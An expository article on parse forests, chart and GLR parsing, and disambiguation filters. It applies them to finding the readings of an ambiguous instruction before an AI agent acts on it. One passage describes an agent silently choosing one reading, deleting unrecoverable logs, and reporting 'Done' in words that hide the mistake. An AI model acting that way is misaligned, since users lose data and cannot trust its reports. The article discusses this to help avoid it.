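# Parse forests and syntactic disambiguation as a model for finding the readings of an AI instruction before acting on it

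## Ambiguous instructions, parse trees and parse forests

The instruction "Delete the logs and backups older than 30 days" has two grammatical structures. In the first, the age limit covers both nouns, so a system would delete old logs and old backups. In the second, it covers only the backups, so the system would delete old backups and every log. A *parse forest* is a compact data structure that holds all the grammatical structures of a sentence, and *syntactic disambiguation* selects the intended one, or at least narrows the set. Both ideas come from parsing, the part of computer science concerned with finding the structure of sentences and program code. A *reading* is one complete way of understanding an instruction, definite enough to act on. Parse forests and disambiguation suggest a design for AI systems in which the system finds the readings of an instruction before deciding whether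 to act or ask.

Parentheses make the two readings easy to see:

- Delete the (logs and backups) older than 30 days.
- Delete the logs and (backups older than 30 days).

Both readings delete old logs and old backups and keep recent backups. They differ only on logs from the past 30 days, which the first reading keeps and the second deletes. An engineer would want those logs if something broke last night. A system that wrongly takes the first reading leaves unwanted logs that another command can delete, but one that wrongly takes the second may destroy logs that nobody can restore.

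### Grammar, trees and forests

A person who knows English can see both structures after a moment's thought, but a program needs rules. A *context-free grammar* is a set of rules, each saying that a phrase of one kind may consist of a given sequence of parts. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, define such a grammar by four things: the kinds of phrase, the words, the rules, and one kind of phrase to start from. "Context-free" means that a rule applies wherever its kind of phrase turns up, whatever stands on either side. A toy grammar for the log instruction fits in seven lines, where the arrow means "may consist of" and the upright bar means "or":

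```
Command → Verb Object
Verb    → delete
Object  → the Items
Items   → Items and Items
Items   → Items Age
Items   → logs | backups
Age     → older than 30 days
```

The second structure arises because the rules for Items can apply inside one another. If the Age rule applies first, it produces a group of items followed by an age limit, and the "and" rule then splits that group into logs and backups. If the "and" rule applies first, it produces two groups, and the age limit belongs only to the second. Both structures use the same rules the same number of times but nest them differently.

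A *parse tree* is a diagram of one such route, with the whole command at the top, its parts on branches below, and the words at the bottom. The first tree has a branch that holds exactly the words "logs and backups", and the second tree does not.

Jurafsky and Martin call a sentence structurally ambiguous when the grammar can assign it more than one parse tree. In their example "old men and women", the modifier may cover both nouns or only the nearer one. The log instruction has the same ambiguity, but its modifier comes after the nouns. Another common kind of ambiguity occurs when a phrase can attach at several places in the tree, as in Groucho Marx's line about shooting an elephant in his pajamas.

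Readers don't notice most structural ambiguity because only one of the structures makes sense. Jurafsky and Martin find several ambiguities in an ordinary newspaper sentence about a presidential address, including whether "nationwide" in "nationwide television and radio" describes the radio as well as the television. A grammar doesn't encode which structures are sensible, so a program that lists every structure will produce many that no writer intended.

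The trees of one sentence repeat most of their material when written out separately. A parse forest stores the repeated parts once. Where the same stretch of words has two or more structures, the forest has a *packed node* that holds the alternatives, a term Tomita used in 1987 in *An Efficient Augmented-Context-Free Parsing Algorithm*. The forest for the log instruction has one packed node, over "logs and backups older than 30 days", with two alternatives. Parsers can build the forest directly, without first writing out the separate trees.

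The forest does not show which tree the speaker meant. Choosing that tree requires disambiguation, which needs another source of knowledge: a convention, a probability, the context, or the user.

The ambiguity has to be resolved before a computer can act, because the languages that computers execute don't allow it. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", which has the same two bracketings as the log instruction. A database query can select films that are (horror or thriller) and have the budget, which applies the budget to both genres, or films that are horror or (thriller and have the budget), which applies it only to thrillers. No single query has both meanings. An agent that turns an instruction into a command has therefore chosen a reading, even if it never considered the other one.

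### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing information

People call an instruction "ambiguous" for at least three different reasons, and a parse forest helps with only one of them.

An instruction is *ambiguous* in the strict sense if it has several definite readings. The log instruction is ambiguous in this way, and each of its readings determines whether to delete or keep every file on the disk.

*Vagueness* is a blurred boundary within one meaning. "Delete the old logs" has a single structure and "old" has its usual sense, but the words don't determine whether a five-week-old log counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) characterizes vagueness by borderline cases, which neither clearly fall under the word nor clearly fall outside it. The linguist Kennedy's *Ambiguity and Vagueness* treats ambiguity and vagueness as distinct kinds of uncertainty that scholars often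 discuss together. A parse forest cannot represent a blurred boundary. A programmer could list "older than 7 days", "older than 30 days" and "older than 90 days" as separate readings, but would be inventing the cut-offs and could go on adding them forever.

*Missing information* is a gap in an instruction whose meaning is clear. If a user says "Delete the logs older than 30 days" without naming a server, an agent with access to three servers doesn't know where to delete them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man with three sisters who says he will visit one of them. His meaning is clear, but he hasn't said which sister he will visit.

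If an instruction is ambiguous, the system can ask the user to choose between stated readings. If it is vague, the system can ask where to draw the line, and if it is incomplete, it can ask for the missing fact. These problems also differ in how a system could notice them. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) says that *ambiguity tends to declare itself*, because the competing readings are present in the request, while nothing in the request points to a missing fact. That is true for a program that parses the request with a grammar, because it gets a tree for each reading and can count them. But readers, both human and machine, can miss an ambiguity because they settle on the sensible structure and never look for another.

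For the final decision about whether to ask, the system can reasonably treat the instruction that names no server as having three readings, one per server, since each completion is definite enough to act on. However, the list of servers comes from an inventory, and the system must first work out that it needs one. The two readings of the log instruction follow from the sentence and the grammar.

Researchers who test AI systems distinguish ambiguity from missing information in different ways. *LHAW* (2026) treats requests with several valid interpretations and requests that lack critical information as two types of ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) also includes missing information under ambiguity, since its prompt for detecting ambiguity defines an ambiguous question partly as one that "lacks sufficient context". *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead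 counts a phrase such as "the old one", where several objects match, as underspecification, its term for an instruction that leaves the operation, the object or the scope unstated. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests ambiguous and missing information as separate conditions and finds that they affect agents differently, so a single score for "handling ambiguity" that covers both can mix different abilities.

Real instructions often combine ambiguity, vagueness and missing information. "Delete the old logs and backups" is ambiguous because "old" may modify one noun or both, vague because "old" has no exact cutoff, and incomplete because it doesn't specify a server. Choosing a parse would resolve the ambiguity but leave the cutoff and the server undetermined.

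### From a list of readings to an action

Applied to instructions, the parsing idea becomes a sequence of steps:

1. List the readings of the instruction.
2. Remove the readings that are impossible in the situation.
3. Group the readings that would make the system do the same thing.
4. If one group remains, act. If several remain, ask the user a question that separates them, or show the result of each.

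The outcome for the log instruction depends on the circumstances. If the user said a minute earlier that this month's logs must stay, the second step removes the reading that deletes them, and the system can go ahead. If the user said nothing like that, but the server moves its logs elsewhere every week and the only ones left on it are more than 30 days old, both readings delete the same files. They are *equivalent readings* in that situation, though not in general, and asking about them would waste the user's time. Two groups of readings reach the last step only when recent logs exist and nothing protects them.

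The system can then ask a *clarifying question*, whose answer rules out some of the readings, such as "Should I delete all the logs, or only those older than 30 days?" Saparina and Lapata propose showing several answers instead. Their models return a list of interpretations, each with its own answer, and the user picks one. In a film search, an extra list of films does no harm. A system cannot carry out both versions of a deletion and let the user keep the better one, but it can show the files it would delete under each reading.

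*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) points out that an agent that asks about everything defeats the purpose of having one. People also read prompts less carefully when they are frequent. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests. The second and third steps are meant to keep questions rare enough for people to read them. Whether a remaining question is worth the interruption depends on how much damage a wrong guess would do, and wrong deletions are among the more damaging mistakes.

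The four steps deal with what an instruction means, not whether the system is allowed to carry it out. Pochampally distinguishes an agent that must determine which of two reports with the same file name the user means from one that asks "May I permanently delete this file?" The second agent may have the right reading of the instruction and still need approval.

### The silent choice

The usual alternative is a *silent choice*, in which the system acts on one reading without telling the user that others existed. Saparina and Lapata report that language models often do this with ambiguous requests, and they count it as a safety risk when the chosen reading is wrong. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, has a similar category called silent failure. For example, an agent told to clean up some data assumes that this means dropping the incomplete rows and writes the code.

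Silently choosing one interpretation is often right, and then it does no harm. People do it all day, and Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) concede in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that models frequently have to do it to be useful. They worry about contested terms such as "hate speech", which have several legitimate meanings, when a model presents one meaning as if it were the only one. They add that so many people use the same few systems that any habit these systems have of settling meanings has effects at scale.

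With the log instruction, the user may not find out that the agent chose the wrong reading. An agent that has deleted every log on the server can report "Done. I deleted the logs and backups older than 30 days." The report is true under the agent's reading. It is also true under the user's reading, but it then leaves out the recent logs that the agent deleted as well, so the user sees nothing to object to. Repeating the instruction back therefore doesn't reveal the mistake. The agent would have to word the report so that it fits only one reading, for instance "I deleted all the logs, and the backups older than 30 days", and to do that it needs to have represented both.

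### What the idea takes from parsing

Tomita (1984), in *Disambiguating Grammatically Ambiguous Sentences By Asking*, described a working program that carried out part of this sequence. It found all the parse trees of a sentence and then asked the user to choose one, and it was designed so that the user need not be a linguist or a computer scientist. For "Mary saw a man with a telescope", it offered two numbered statements: the seeing took place with a telescope, or the man was with a telescope. Tomita credits Martin Kay's earlier MIND system as perhaps the first to disambiguate sentences by asking.

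That program was designed for English–Japanese translation. It resolved ambiguity in grammatical structure but not most other kinds, such as what a pronoun refers to. It also kept asking questions until only one tree was left, without checking whether the remaining candidates would have led to the same translation. An agent that deletes files needs both missing abilities more than a translator did, because many ambiguities in its instructions are not grammatical and many readings have the same effect.

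Other researchers have since worked on those parts one at a time. Saparina and Lapata train a language model to list an instruction's readings without a grammar. Pochampally tests the final decision, whether to act or check with the user. Researchers have built and tested these parts more than the full sequence of listing readings, grouping them and choosing an action. A parser that returns a forest has found every structure its grammar allows, but a list of an instruction's readings may be incomplete, because nobody has a grammar of everything an instruction might mean.

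## How a parser stores every structure of a sentence

Writing out the structures by hand works for the log instruction, which has only two. Longer instructions soon outgrow that method. Church and Patil (1982), in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, warned that some quite natural English sentences have hundreds of parse trees, perhaps thousands. Their best-known example starts small:

> Put the block in the box on the table.

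Either the block is already in the box and should go onto the table, or the block should go into a box that stands on the table. If the speaker adds "in the kitchen", the command has five structures. A fourth prepositional phrase brings the number to 14.

### The five trees of the block command

A small grammar can produce these structures. VP stands for verb phrase (here, the whole command), NP for noun phrase, and PP for prepositional phrase, such as "in the box".

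```
VP → V NP PP
NP → NP PP
NP → the block | the box | the table | the kitchen
PP → P NP
V  → put
P  → in | on
```

The VP rule reflects the fact that "put" takes both a thing to move and a destination. The rule NP → NP PP lets a prepositional phrase modify the noun phrase before it, and since the result is also an NP, the rule can apply again.

Finding the trees of "Put the block in the box on the table in the kitchen" by hand takes two steps. The first is to choose where the destination begins, which can be at any of the three prepositions. The second is to work out how the remaining words group together.

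If the destination begins at "in the box", the thing to move is simply "the block". The destination names a box, and its description has two groupings:

1. Put [the block] [in the box [on the table in the kitchen]]. The table is in the kitchen.
2. Put [the block] [in [the box on the table] in the kitchen]. The box on the table is in the kitchen.

If the destination begins at "on the table", each side has only one grouping:

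3. Put [the block in the box] [on the table in the kitchen].

If the destination is "in the kitchen", the thing to move is "the block in the box on the table", which again has two groupings:

4. Put [the block in [the box on the table]] [in the kitchen]. The box is on the table.
5. Put [[the block in the box] on the table] [in the kitchen]. The block is on the table.

The same procedure counts the structures for any number of phrases. For each place where the destination could begin, it multiplies the number of structures on the left by the number on the right. It then adds the products. For three phrases, the count is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5.

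The totals are the *Catalan numbers*, a well-known series in combinatorics. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b objects out of a, then a command with n prepositional phrases has

Cat(n) = C(2n, n) − C(2n, n − 1)

trees. Church and Patil explain the formula with parentheses. C(2n, n) counts all the ways to arrange n opening and n closing parentheses in a row, and C(2n, n − 1) counts the faulty arrangements, in which some parenthesis closes before it has opened. What remains is the number of proper nestings, and each nesting corresponds to one tree. With n = 3 there are 20 arrangements, 15 of them faulty, which leaves five.

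For one to five phrases the formula gives 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42, and for nine it gives 4,862. Church and Patil checked the series against their own parser, EQSP, on sentences such as "It was the number of products of products of products", and it found exactly the predicted number of trees for as many as nine phrases. (Their printed list has a slip: it gives Cat(7) as 469, but the formula yields 3,432 − 3,003 = 429.)

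They call such constructions "every way ambiguous" because every way of nesting the parts is grammatical. Chains of "and" are ambiguous in the same way, as are nouns stacked in front of other nouns. A different verb can add more structures. "Put" takes one phrase as its destination, but "see" needs none, so a phrase after "see" may also describe the event. That is why "Mary saw a man in the park with a telescope" has five trees in Tomita's 1984 grammar, even with only two prepositional phrases.

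### Building phrases from short to long

A program that built the trees one at a time would analyse "in the kitchen" again for each one. *Chart parsing* avoids this by recording every phrase it finds. The chart is a table with one cell for each stretch of consecutive words, and the cell lists the kinds of phrase that the stretch can form. The parser fills in the short stretches first. For a longer stretch, it tries every way to split it in two, looks up both parts in the table, and checks whether a rule joins them.

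Jurafsky and Martin describe the most widely used version, the CKY algorithm, named after Cocke, Kasami and Younger. It accepts only rules that join exactly two phrases or introduce a single word, so it needs the VP rule in two steps: "put" and the thing to move form a temporary unit, and that unit joins the destination. Leaving this detail aside, the parser treats the block command as follows:

1. It enters "the block", "the box", "the table" and "the kitchen" as NPs.
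2. It joins each preposition to the NP after it, which gives the PPs "in the box", "on the table" and "in the kitchen".
3. It joins neighbouring NPs and PPs into "the block in the box", "the box on the table" and "the table in the kitchen".
4. It puts a preposition in front of the longer NPs, which gives "in the box on the table" and "on the table in the kitchen".
5. It reaches "the block in the box on the table" and finds two places to divide it: after "the block" or after "the box". Both divisions produce an NP. The same happens with "the box on the table in the kitchen".
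6. It puts "in" before "the box on the table in the kitchen", which gives the longest PP.
7. It finds three ways to divide the whole command into "put", an NP and a PP.

If the chart records only the kinds of phrase, the parser can determine that the command is grammatical but not what its trees are. Jurafsky and Martin fix this by adding pointers from each entry to the entries it came from, and by allowing a cell to hold the same kind of phrase more than once.

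The chart also stores phrases that belong to no complete tree. "The block in the box on the table in the kitchen" is a grammatical NP with five structures, but it includes every word after "put", so the verb has no destination. Billot and Lang, in *The Structure of Shared Forests in Ambiguous Parsing*, distinguish charts, which may contain such phrases, from *shared forests*, which keep only the phrases that occur in at least one complete tree.

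### Sharing and packing

A parse forest saves space by *sharing* repeated subtrees. It stores each one once, and every larger phrase that contains it points to that copy. It also saves space by *packing* alternative structures into a single node, called a packed node. The alternatives must all form the same kind of phrase, and larger phrases point to the node without specifying which alternative they contain.

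The forest for the five-tree command has 16 nodes, not counting the separate entries for the verb and the prepositions. A number on the right refers to another line of the list.

```
 1  NP  the block
 2  NP  the box
 3  NP  the table
 4  NP  the kitchen
 5  PP  in the box                              = in + 2
 6  PP  on the table                            = on + 3
 7  PP  in the kitchen                          = in + 4
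 8  NP  the block in the box                    = 1 + 5
 9  NP  the box on the table                    = 2 + 6
10  NP  the table in the kitchen                = 3 + 7
11  PP  in the box on the table                 = in + 9
12  PP  on the table in the kitchen             = on + 10
13  NP  the block in the box on the table       PACKED

= 1 + 11

or = 8 + 6
14  NP  the box on the table in the kitchen     PACKED

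= 2 + 12

or = 9 + 7
15  PP  in the box on the table in the kitchen  = in + 14
16  VP  the whole command                       PACKED

= put + 1 + 15

or = put + 8 + 12

or = put + 13 + 7
```

Nodes 10, 14 and 16 share node 7, "in the kitchen", which is listed once and which all three point to. Written out separately, the five trees would each need ten of the listed phrases, or 50 in all.

*Shared Packed Parse Forest (SPPF)*, a page in the documentation of the parsing library Lark, explains how to recover the trees by starting at the top, choosing one alternative at each packed node reached, and following every part of that alternative. Choosing "put + 13 + 7" at node 16 leads to node 13, where a second choice decides between trees 4 and 5. Choosing "put + 8 + 12" leads to no further packed node, so it yields tree 3.

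Billot and Lang show that the list is itself a grammar. Each node is a symbol, and a packed node is a symbol with several rules, so node 13 has the rules 13 → 1 11 and 13 → 8 6. *Tabular Parsing* defines a parse forest as a context-free grammar that generates only the one sentence and whose trees match the sentence's trees one to one. Billot and Lang also point out that in the limiting case, where nothing is known about the sentence, its forest is the complete grammar of the language.

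### Tomita's parser

Tomita developed the packed forest by adapting a technique from compilers, the programs that translate source code for a machine. Many compilers use an *LR parser*, which reads from left to right and keeps the phrases it has built on a stack. At each step, the parser uses a table computed in advance from the grammar to decide whether to *shift*, which puts the next word on the stack, or *reduce*, which combines the topmost items into a larger phrase. This is very fast, but it requires a grammar that never allows more than one action at any step.

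The block grammar leaves open whether to reduce or shift. Suppose the parser has read "put the block in the box" and the next word is "on". It may reduce "in the box" to a finished PP, or it may shift "on" so that "on the table" can describe the box. The simplest remedy is to copy the stack and pursue both options, but the copies multiply. In Tomita's example, "I saw a man on the bed in the apartment with a telescope", the parser holds 14 stacks by the time it has read "with", and each would analyse "a telescope" separately.

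Tomita's solution was the *graph-structured stack*. When two stacks reach the same state, the parser merges their tops and continues with one. When a stack splits, the parser splits only the part that differs and keeps a single copy of the common base. As a result, the parser never analyses the same words twice in the same way, and the forest shares structure without extra bookkeeping. Like the forest for the block command, Tomita's forest for "I saw a man in the apartment with a telescope" has five trees and three packed nodes, one with three alternatives and two with two each.

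Nozohoor-Farshi, in *Handling of Ill-designed Grammars in Tomita's Parsing Algorithm*, found that the original algorithm could not properly handle some grammars with empty rules, and repaired it. Parsers descended from that algorithm are known as GLR parsers. GNU Bison, a widely used parser generator, offers a GLR mode, and Tree-sitter uses the method to highlight code in editors. Vo, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of General Context-Free Parsers*, implemented six general algorithms in the same programming language and ran them on 22 grammars, from arithmetic expressions to C++ and Java. The GLR parsers were the fastest of the six. On grammars that an ordinary LR parser can also handle, they took about three times as long as the LR parser. These grammars describe code and data formats, which are less ambiguous than English, but the result does show that finding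 every structure need not be slow.

### Why so many trees fit

The number of trees grows exponentially with the length of the command, while the forest grows much more slowly. Extending the list above to longer commands of the same form gives these figures, where a "combination" is one line with a plus sign in it:

| Prepositional phrases | Trees | Nodes in the forest | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
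| 2 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 42 | 36 | 50 |
| 9 | 4,862 | 100 | 210 |
| 20 | 6,564,120,420 | 441 | 1,750 |

The forest stores the individual choices that combine to form each tree. If a sentence has a subject with five structures and a predicate with five structures, it has 25 trees, but the forest stores the subject and predicate structures separately. Church and Patil recommend keeping parses in this "factored form" to avoid listing every combination. A program can always multiply them out later without losing any.

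Billot and Lang show that every context-free grammar has a shared forest whose size grows at most with the cube of the sentence's length, so doubling the length raises the bound eightfold. Each node is identified by a kind of phrase, a starting point and an end point, so the number of nodes grows at most with the square of the length. An alternative that joins two parts is also identified by the point where they meet, which adds another factor of the length. They report that in practice the growth is often only linear.

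The cubic bound depends on joining parts two at a time. A rule with five parts has four boundaries between them, and each can vary independently. In *The Computational Complexity of Tomita's Algorithm*, Johnson (1989) constructed grammars with increasingly long rules to show that, for any fixed power of the sentence's length, some grammar produces a plain packed forest that exceeds it. Billot and Lang avoid this by storing the parts of a phrase as a chain of pairs, without changing the user's grammar. Johnson also found grammars for which the work of Tomita's parser grows exponentially with the size of the grammar. He adds that the parser is significantly faster in practice than Earley's algorithm, a chart parser with a better worst-case guarantee, so these results bear more on the choice of grammar than on the choice of parser.

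Tomita measured sentences with up to about a million parses and found that the number of nodes grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of parses. He notes in a footnote that this holds in practice but not in theory. In the table above, the number of nodes grows with the square of the number of phrases, which is closer to the square of the logarithm of the number of trees and still tiny next to the number of trees.

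Some grammars allow infinitely many trees for a single sentence. A grammar is *cyclic* if a phrase can consist only of another phrase of the same kind. If the block grammar also had the rules NP → Group and Group → NP, "the block" could be an NP, or an NP made of a Group made of an NP, and so on. Each round would add two levels to the tree but no words to the sentence. The forest stays finite because it can contain a loop, in which the NP node points to the Group node and the Group node points back. Billot and Lang note that a forest is free of loops only when the number of trees is finite.

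Many chart parsers assume that the grammar has no such rules. Lang, in *Parsing Incomplete Sentences*, considers this assumption reasonable for natural and programming languages, but he needed loops to parse sentences with a gap of unknown length. For an instruction, the main problem with a loop is that it distorts the count of trees. The trees it generates can all mean the same thing, so a system that measured ambiguity by the number of trees would report infinite ambiguity for a harmless command.

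### Every structure that the grammar permits

With the grammar above, the block command has five trees. But "in the kitchen" could also describe where the whole action takes place, as in "Chop the onions in the kitchen". The block grammar has no rule for that, but Jurafsky and Martin's small grammar of English has one, VP → VP PP. Adding it raises the count to nine trees.

Nothing in the five-tree forest shows that four structures are missing. The forest contains every structure its grammar allows, and a reader who assumes it contains every structure English allows will trust it too far. A forest can also contain too many structures. Billot and Lang observe that a parser whose grammar only approximates the language will often find ambiguities it cannot resolve, and some of these may come from structures that a fuller grammar would exclude.

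### Where the readings part

In a forest, the packed nodes mark the points where the five trees differ. A system that printed the trees as a list would have to compare them to find those points. Tomita's 1984 program did this by turning each tree into a list of plain statements, such as "the man is in the park", and searching the lists for statements that would distinguish the trees.

For the block command, the main ambiguity is where the block should go, and the three alternatives in node 16 are the three destinations open to an agent. The other two packed nodes matter only for some destinations. If the block belongs in the kitchen, node 13 leaves open whether "on the table" describes the block or the box, and node 14 no longer matters. If the block belongs on the table, no ambiguity remains. An agent therefore needs at most two questions to choose among the five trees. Tomita later reported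 a method for questioning the user directly from the forest with as few questions as possible.

A fact about the situation can also remove several trees at once. Suppose the box is empty. Nodes 8 and 13 both describe a block that is in the box, so both can be struck out. This eliminates trees 3, 4 and 5 and leaves only the alternative in which the block goes into the box. A program working from a list would have to check each tree separately, which is easy for five trees but impractical for six billion. Similarly, a parser can attach weights to the alternatives instead of scoring every tree.

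Packing works only if the rest of the sentence does not depend on which alternative is chosen inside the node. Context-free rules guarantee this, but many practical grammars add checks, such as whether subject and verb agree in number. If the alternatives in a packed node differ in a feature that such a check uses, the parser has to unpack the node. Tomita expected this to be rare for the ambiguities that cause most of the growth, including phrase attachment and cases like "pregnant women and children".

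Church and Patil also saw that a compact record could help a parser decide when to call other routines that deal with meaning, some of which are slow. The parser can use the tree counts to work out in advance how many trees each possible answer would rule out. In the fragment "to total with products near profits", the word "total" may be a noun, which gives five trees, or a verb, which gives two. Learning that it is a verb removes five of the seven trees, while learning that it is a noun removes only two. The parser can therefore put off calling a slow routine until it is likely to remove enough trees to justify the time, and can decide the order of its calls in the same way.

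## How one structure is chosen: filters, conventions and probabilities

The forest for the block command holds five trees, but an agent can put the block in only one place. Designers of programming languages use fixed rules to choose among the trees, while designers of systems for English have relied more on facts about the situation and statistics from earlier sentences. All these methods take a set of trees and return a smaller set, which is the starting point of a theory from 1994.

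### Filters

The theory comes from Klint and Visser, in *Using Filters for the Disambiguation of Context-free Grammars*. They define a *filter* as a function F that maps a set of trees Φ to a subset of it:

F(Φ) ⊆ Φ

A filter can discard trees but cannot add or repair them. The five-tree forest lacked the structure in which "in the kitchen" describes where the whole action takes place, and no filter can supply it.

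A filter is *completely disambiguating* if it leaves at most one tree for any input. If it leaves none, the sentence is no longer in the language, and a compiler would report an error. A stricter property, *completeness*, which Klint and Visser take from the computer scientist Mikkel Thorup, requires exactly one tree to survive for every sentence the grammar generates. They don't expect every language to have it, since a Pascal program with type errors has a parse tree but should still be rejected. An agent needs to distinguish one surviving tree from none. If none survives, either the instruction doesn't fit the situation or the filter is wrong, and the agent should tell the user in either case.

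Neither property guarantees that the remaining tree is the one the writer meant. For example, a filter that always kept the first tree in memory would be complete, even though that tree could be the wrong one.

Some filters test each tree by itself and discard those with a forbidden feature. Others compare trees and discard a tree if the set contains one that is preferred to it. Klint and Visser give the example of a plus sign that can add either natural numbers or real numbers. For the sum of two natural numbers, both trees are legal, and the filter keeps the natural-number tree. If one of the numbers is real, only the real-number tree exists, so the filter keeps it. With consistent preferences, comparison therefore always leaves at least one tree from a finite set, while testing each tree by itself may leave none.

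The order of filters can matter. Suppose a system applies two filters to "Delete the logs and backups older than 30 days". A preference filter ranks first the structures that attach a modifier to the nearest noun, and keeps only those ranked highest. A consistency filter removes any structure that conflicts with the user's earlier request to keep this month's logs. If the preference filter runs first, it keeps only the structure in which the age limit covers just the backups. Acting on that structure would delete every log, so the consistency filter removes it and nothing is left. If the consistency filter runs first, it removes that structure, and the preference filter keeps the safe one that remains. Klint and Visser call two filters *commutative* if their order makes no difference. These two are not, which is a good reason to remove impossible readings before choosing among the rest.

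A parser can also apply filters at different times. Filtering after parsing is the most general method, because a filter with access to complete trees can use any information in them. It also makes new filters easy to try without changing the parser. But the parser then builds many trees that are later discarded, and a filter that needs complete trees loses the benefit of packing.

The parser can filter earlier if the filter is *local*. When a local filter rejects a structure for some stretch of words, no tree for the whole sentence that survives the filter can contain that structure, so the parser can apply the filter to each packed node as soon as it builds it. A *global* filter may reject a phrase in isolation but accept it as part of a longer sentence, so the parser has to wait for the whole sentence. Klint and Visser recommend defining every filter as if it ran after parsing, and then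 looking for ways to run it sooner. For operator priority rules, they show how to build the check into Earley's chart parser. The check only has to compare the rule at the top of a phrase with the rules of its immediate parts.

They mention the user once in their outline of methods, where they say that the user may have to resolve the ambiguity interactively "as a last resort". The software for SDF, the grammar notation they were working on, already did this with dialogs for the cases that its priority rules left open. In their terms, the user's answer is one more filter. Putting it last makes sense for a programming language, because having to ask the user means that the designer forgot a rule. For an instruction in English, there may be no rule that settles the ambiguity, and only the user knows what was meant.

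### Conventions

In arithmetic, "a + b * c" could be grouped as (a + b) * c or a + (b * c), and schoolchildren learn that the second is right. Klint and Visser express this rule as a ban. Because * has priority over +, a sum may not be a direct part of a product unless it stands in parentheses, which rules out the first grouping. Rules of *associativity* cover repeated operators. The expression 8 − 3 − 2 equals 3 if the subtractions group from the left, which is the usual convention, and 7 if they group from the right.

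With three operators there are five trees, the same number as for the block command. Klint and Visser work out which convention each tree of "a + b * c + d" would require:

| Tree | Convention under which it is correct |
|---|---|
| (a + b) * (c + d) | + has priority over * |
| ((a + b) * c) + d | + and * rank equally and group from the left |
| (a + (b * c)) + d | * has priority over +, and + groups from the left |
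| a + ((b * c) + d) | * has priority over +, and + groups from the right |
| a + (b * (c + d)) | + and * rank equally and group from the right |

They use this for languages such as Prolog, where programmers can define operators and declare their priorities. The parser collects each tree's requirements and discards the trees that contradict the declarations. Under the ordinary rules of arithmetic, only the third tree remains.

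Conventions are harder to write than this example suggests. Programmers know one difficult case as the *dangling else*:

```
if A then if B then X else Y
```

In "if A then if B then X else Y", the "else" could belong to either "if". If it belongs to the second, Y happens when A is true and B is false. If it belongs to the first, Y happens when A is false. Most languages attach it to the nearest "if". Klint and Visser first try a priority rule that forbids a conditional without an "else" as a direct part of a conditional with one. This removes the unwanted tree, but it also removes the only tree of "if A then X else if B then Y", a common, unambiguous statement. Their corrected rule also covers conditionals nested deeper in the tree, but it forbids one without an "else" only at the end of the "then" part, where the "else" that follows could attach to it.

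*Parsing Expression Grammars* (Ford, 2004) avoids the need for filters by changing the meaning of a grammar rule. The order of a rule's alternatives has no effect in a context-free grammar, but in a parsing expression grammar the parser tries them in the order written and keeps the first that matches. If the designer lists the conditional with an "else" before the one without, the parser follows the usual convention. Every input has at most one structure, and parsing time grows only in proportion to the input's length.

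The order can also have effects the designer didn't intend. If a rule lists "a" first and "a b" second, the parser never uses the second alternative, because any input that matches it also matches the first. Ford notes that no general procedure can determine whether two alternatives could change places without changing the language. He describes his method as avoiding ambiguity by "not introducing ambiguity in the first place". This is a drawback for an agent that should notice ambiguity. The grammar fixes the choice and the parser never builds the other structure, so the agent has no record that one existed.

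Programmers can live with silent choices of this kind because the rules are public. When a piece of C++ could be either a definition or another kind of code, the specification treats it as a definition. Programmers can look this rule up and use parentheses or braces where they want the other reading. They also get feedback when they forget a rule. In the C++ of 2004, they had to put a space between two closing angle brackets, because the compiler would otherwise read the pair as an operator. Omitting the space usually produced an error message and did no harm.

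People writing ordinary English have no such rulebook. Someone who writes "If the build fails, restart it if the queue is empty, otherwise notify me" may want a message when the build has failed and the queue is not empty, or whenever the build succeeds. The nearest-"if" convention selects the first reading, but few people who write such a sentence have heard of it, and those who have may not expect it to apply. A company could adopt a rule for its own agent and document it, which would make the agent predictable to its developers, but most users would go on writing as before. For the log instruction, the rule that a modifier belongs to the nearest noun selects the structure that deletes every log.

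A rulebook also covers only the ambiguities its designers foresaw. Tratt, in *Direct left recursive parsing expression grammars*, points out that combining two grammars may create new ambiguities, and that no general method can find them all in advance. Instructions to agents often combine languages this way, with file patterns, dates and code fragments inside an English sentence.

### Pruning by the situation

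Even some programming languages can't be parsed from the grammar alone. C's grammar allows two readings of the line "a * b;". If "a" is a variable, the line multiplies two numbers, but if "a" is the name of a type, it declares "b" as a pointer. Ford notes that parsers for C and C++ therefore have to keep a table of type names as they read.

The empty box ruled out three trees of the block command in the same way, since no "block in the box" existed. But a parse forest contains only words and kinds of phrase, so a program cannot compare it directly with the contents of a room. The program needs a *logical form* for each phrase, a formal expression of what the phrase means. For "the block in the box", this is roughly "the x such that x is a block and x is in the box". The program can then look for such an x in its *world model*, a record of which objects exist and how they are arranged.

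*Storing Logical Form in a Shared-Packed Forest* (Harper, 1994) describes a parser that links logical forms to the nodes of the forest. In one example, "Every man saw the boy with his binoculars", either the men use binoculars or the boy has them. If the world model has no boy with binoculars, the program deletes the node for the noun phrase "the boy with his binoculars" and the alternative that uses it, and one structure remains. Each node lists the larger phrases that contain it, so the program can find them without searching.

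Storing the logical forms can cancel out the space saved by packing, because a phrase with five structures may have five meanings. Harper measured three ways of storing them. For a sentence with five prepositional phrases and 132 parses, the forest took 6,526 bytes without logical forms.

| What the forest stores | Size in bytes |
|---|---|
| No logical forms | 6,526 |
| A separate node for each logical form | 1,477,644 |
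| All logical forms of a phrase in one packed node | 1,475,418 |
| A procedure that builds the logical forms on demand | 9,658 |

The last method makes the forest about 50% larger, while the other two make it more than 200 times as large. This method works because the program rarely needs the meaning of the whole sentence under every structure. It can build the meanings of the few phrases where the trees differ, test them, and delete those that fail.

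When a program tests a phrase against its world model, it has to use the state the room will be in when the agent acts on that phrase, which requires predicting the effects of earlier steps. Suppose the box is empty and the instruction is "Drop the block into the box, then put the block in the box on the table." By the time the agent reaches the second step, the box will contain a block. If the program tested "the block in the box" against the present state of the room, it would find no such block and delete a valid structure.

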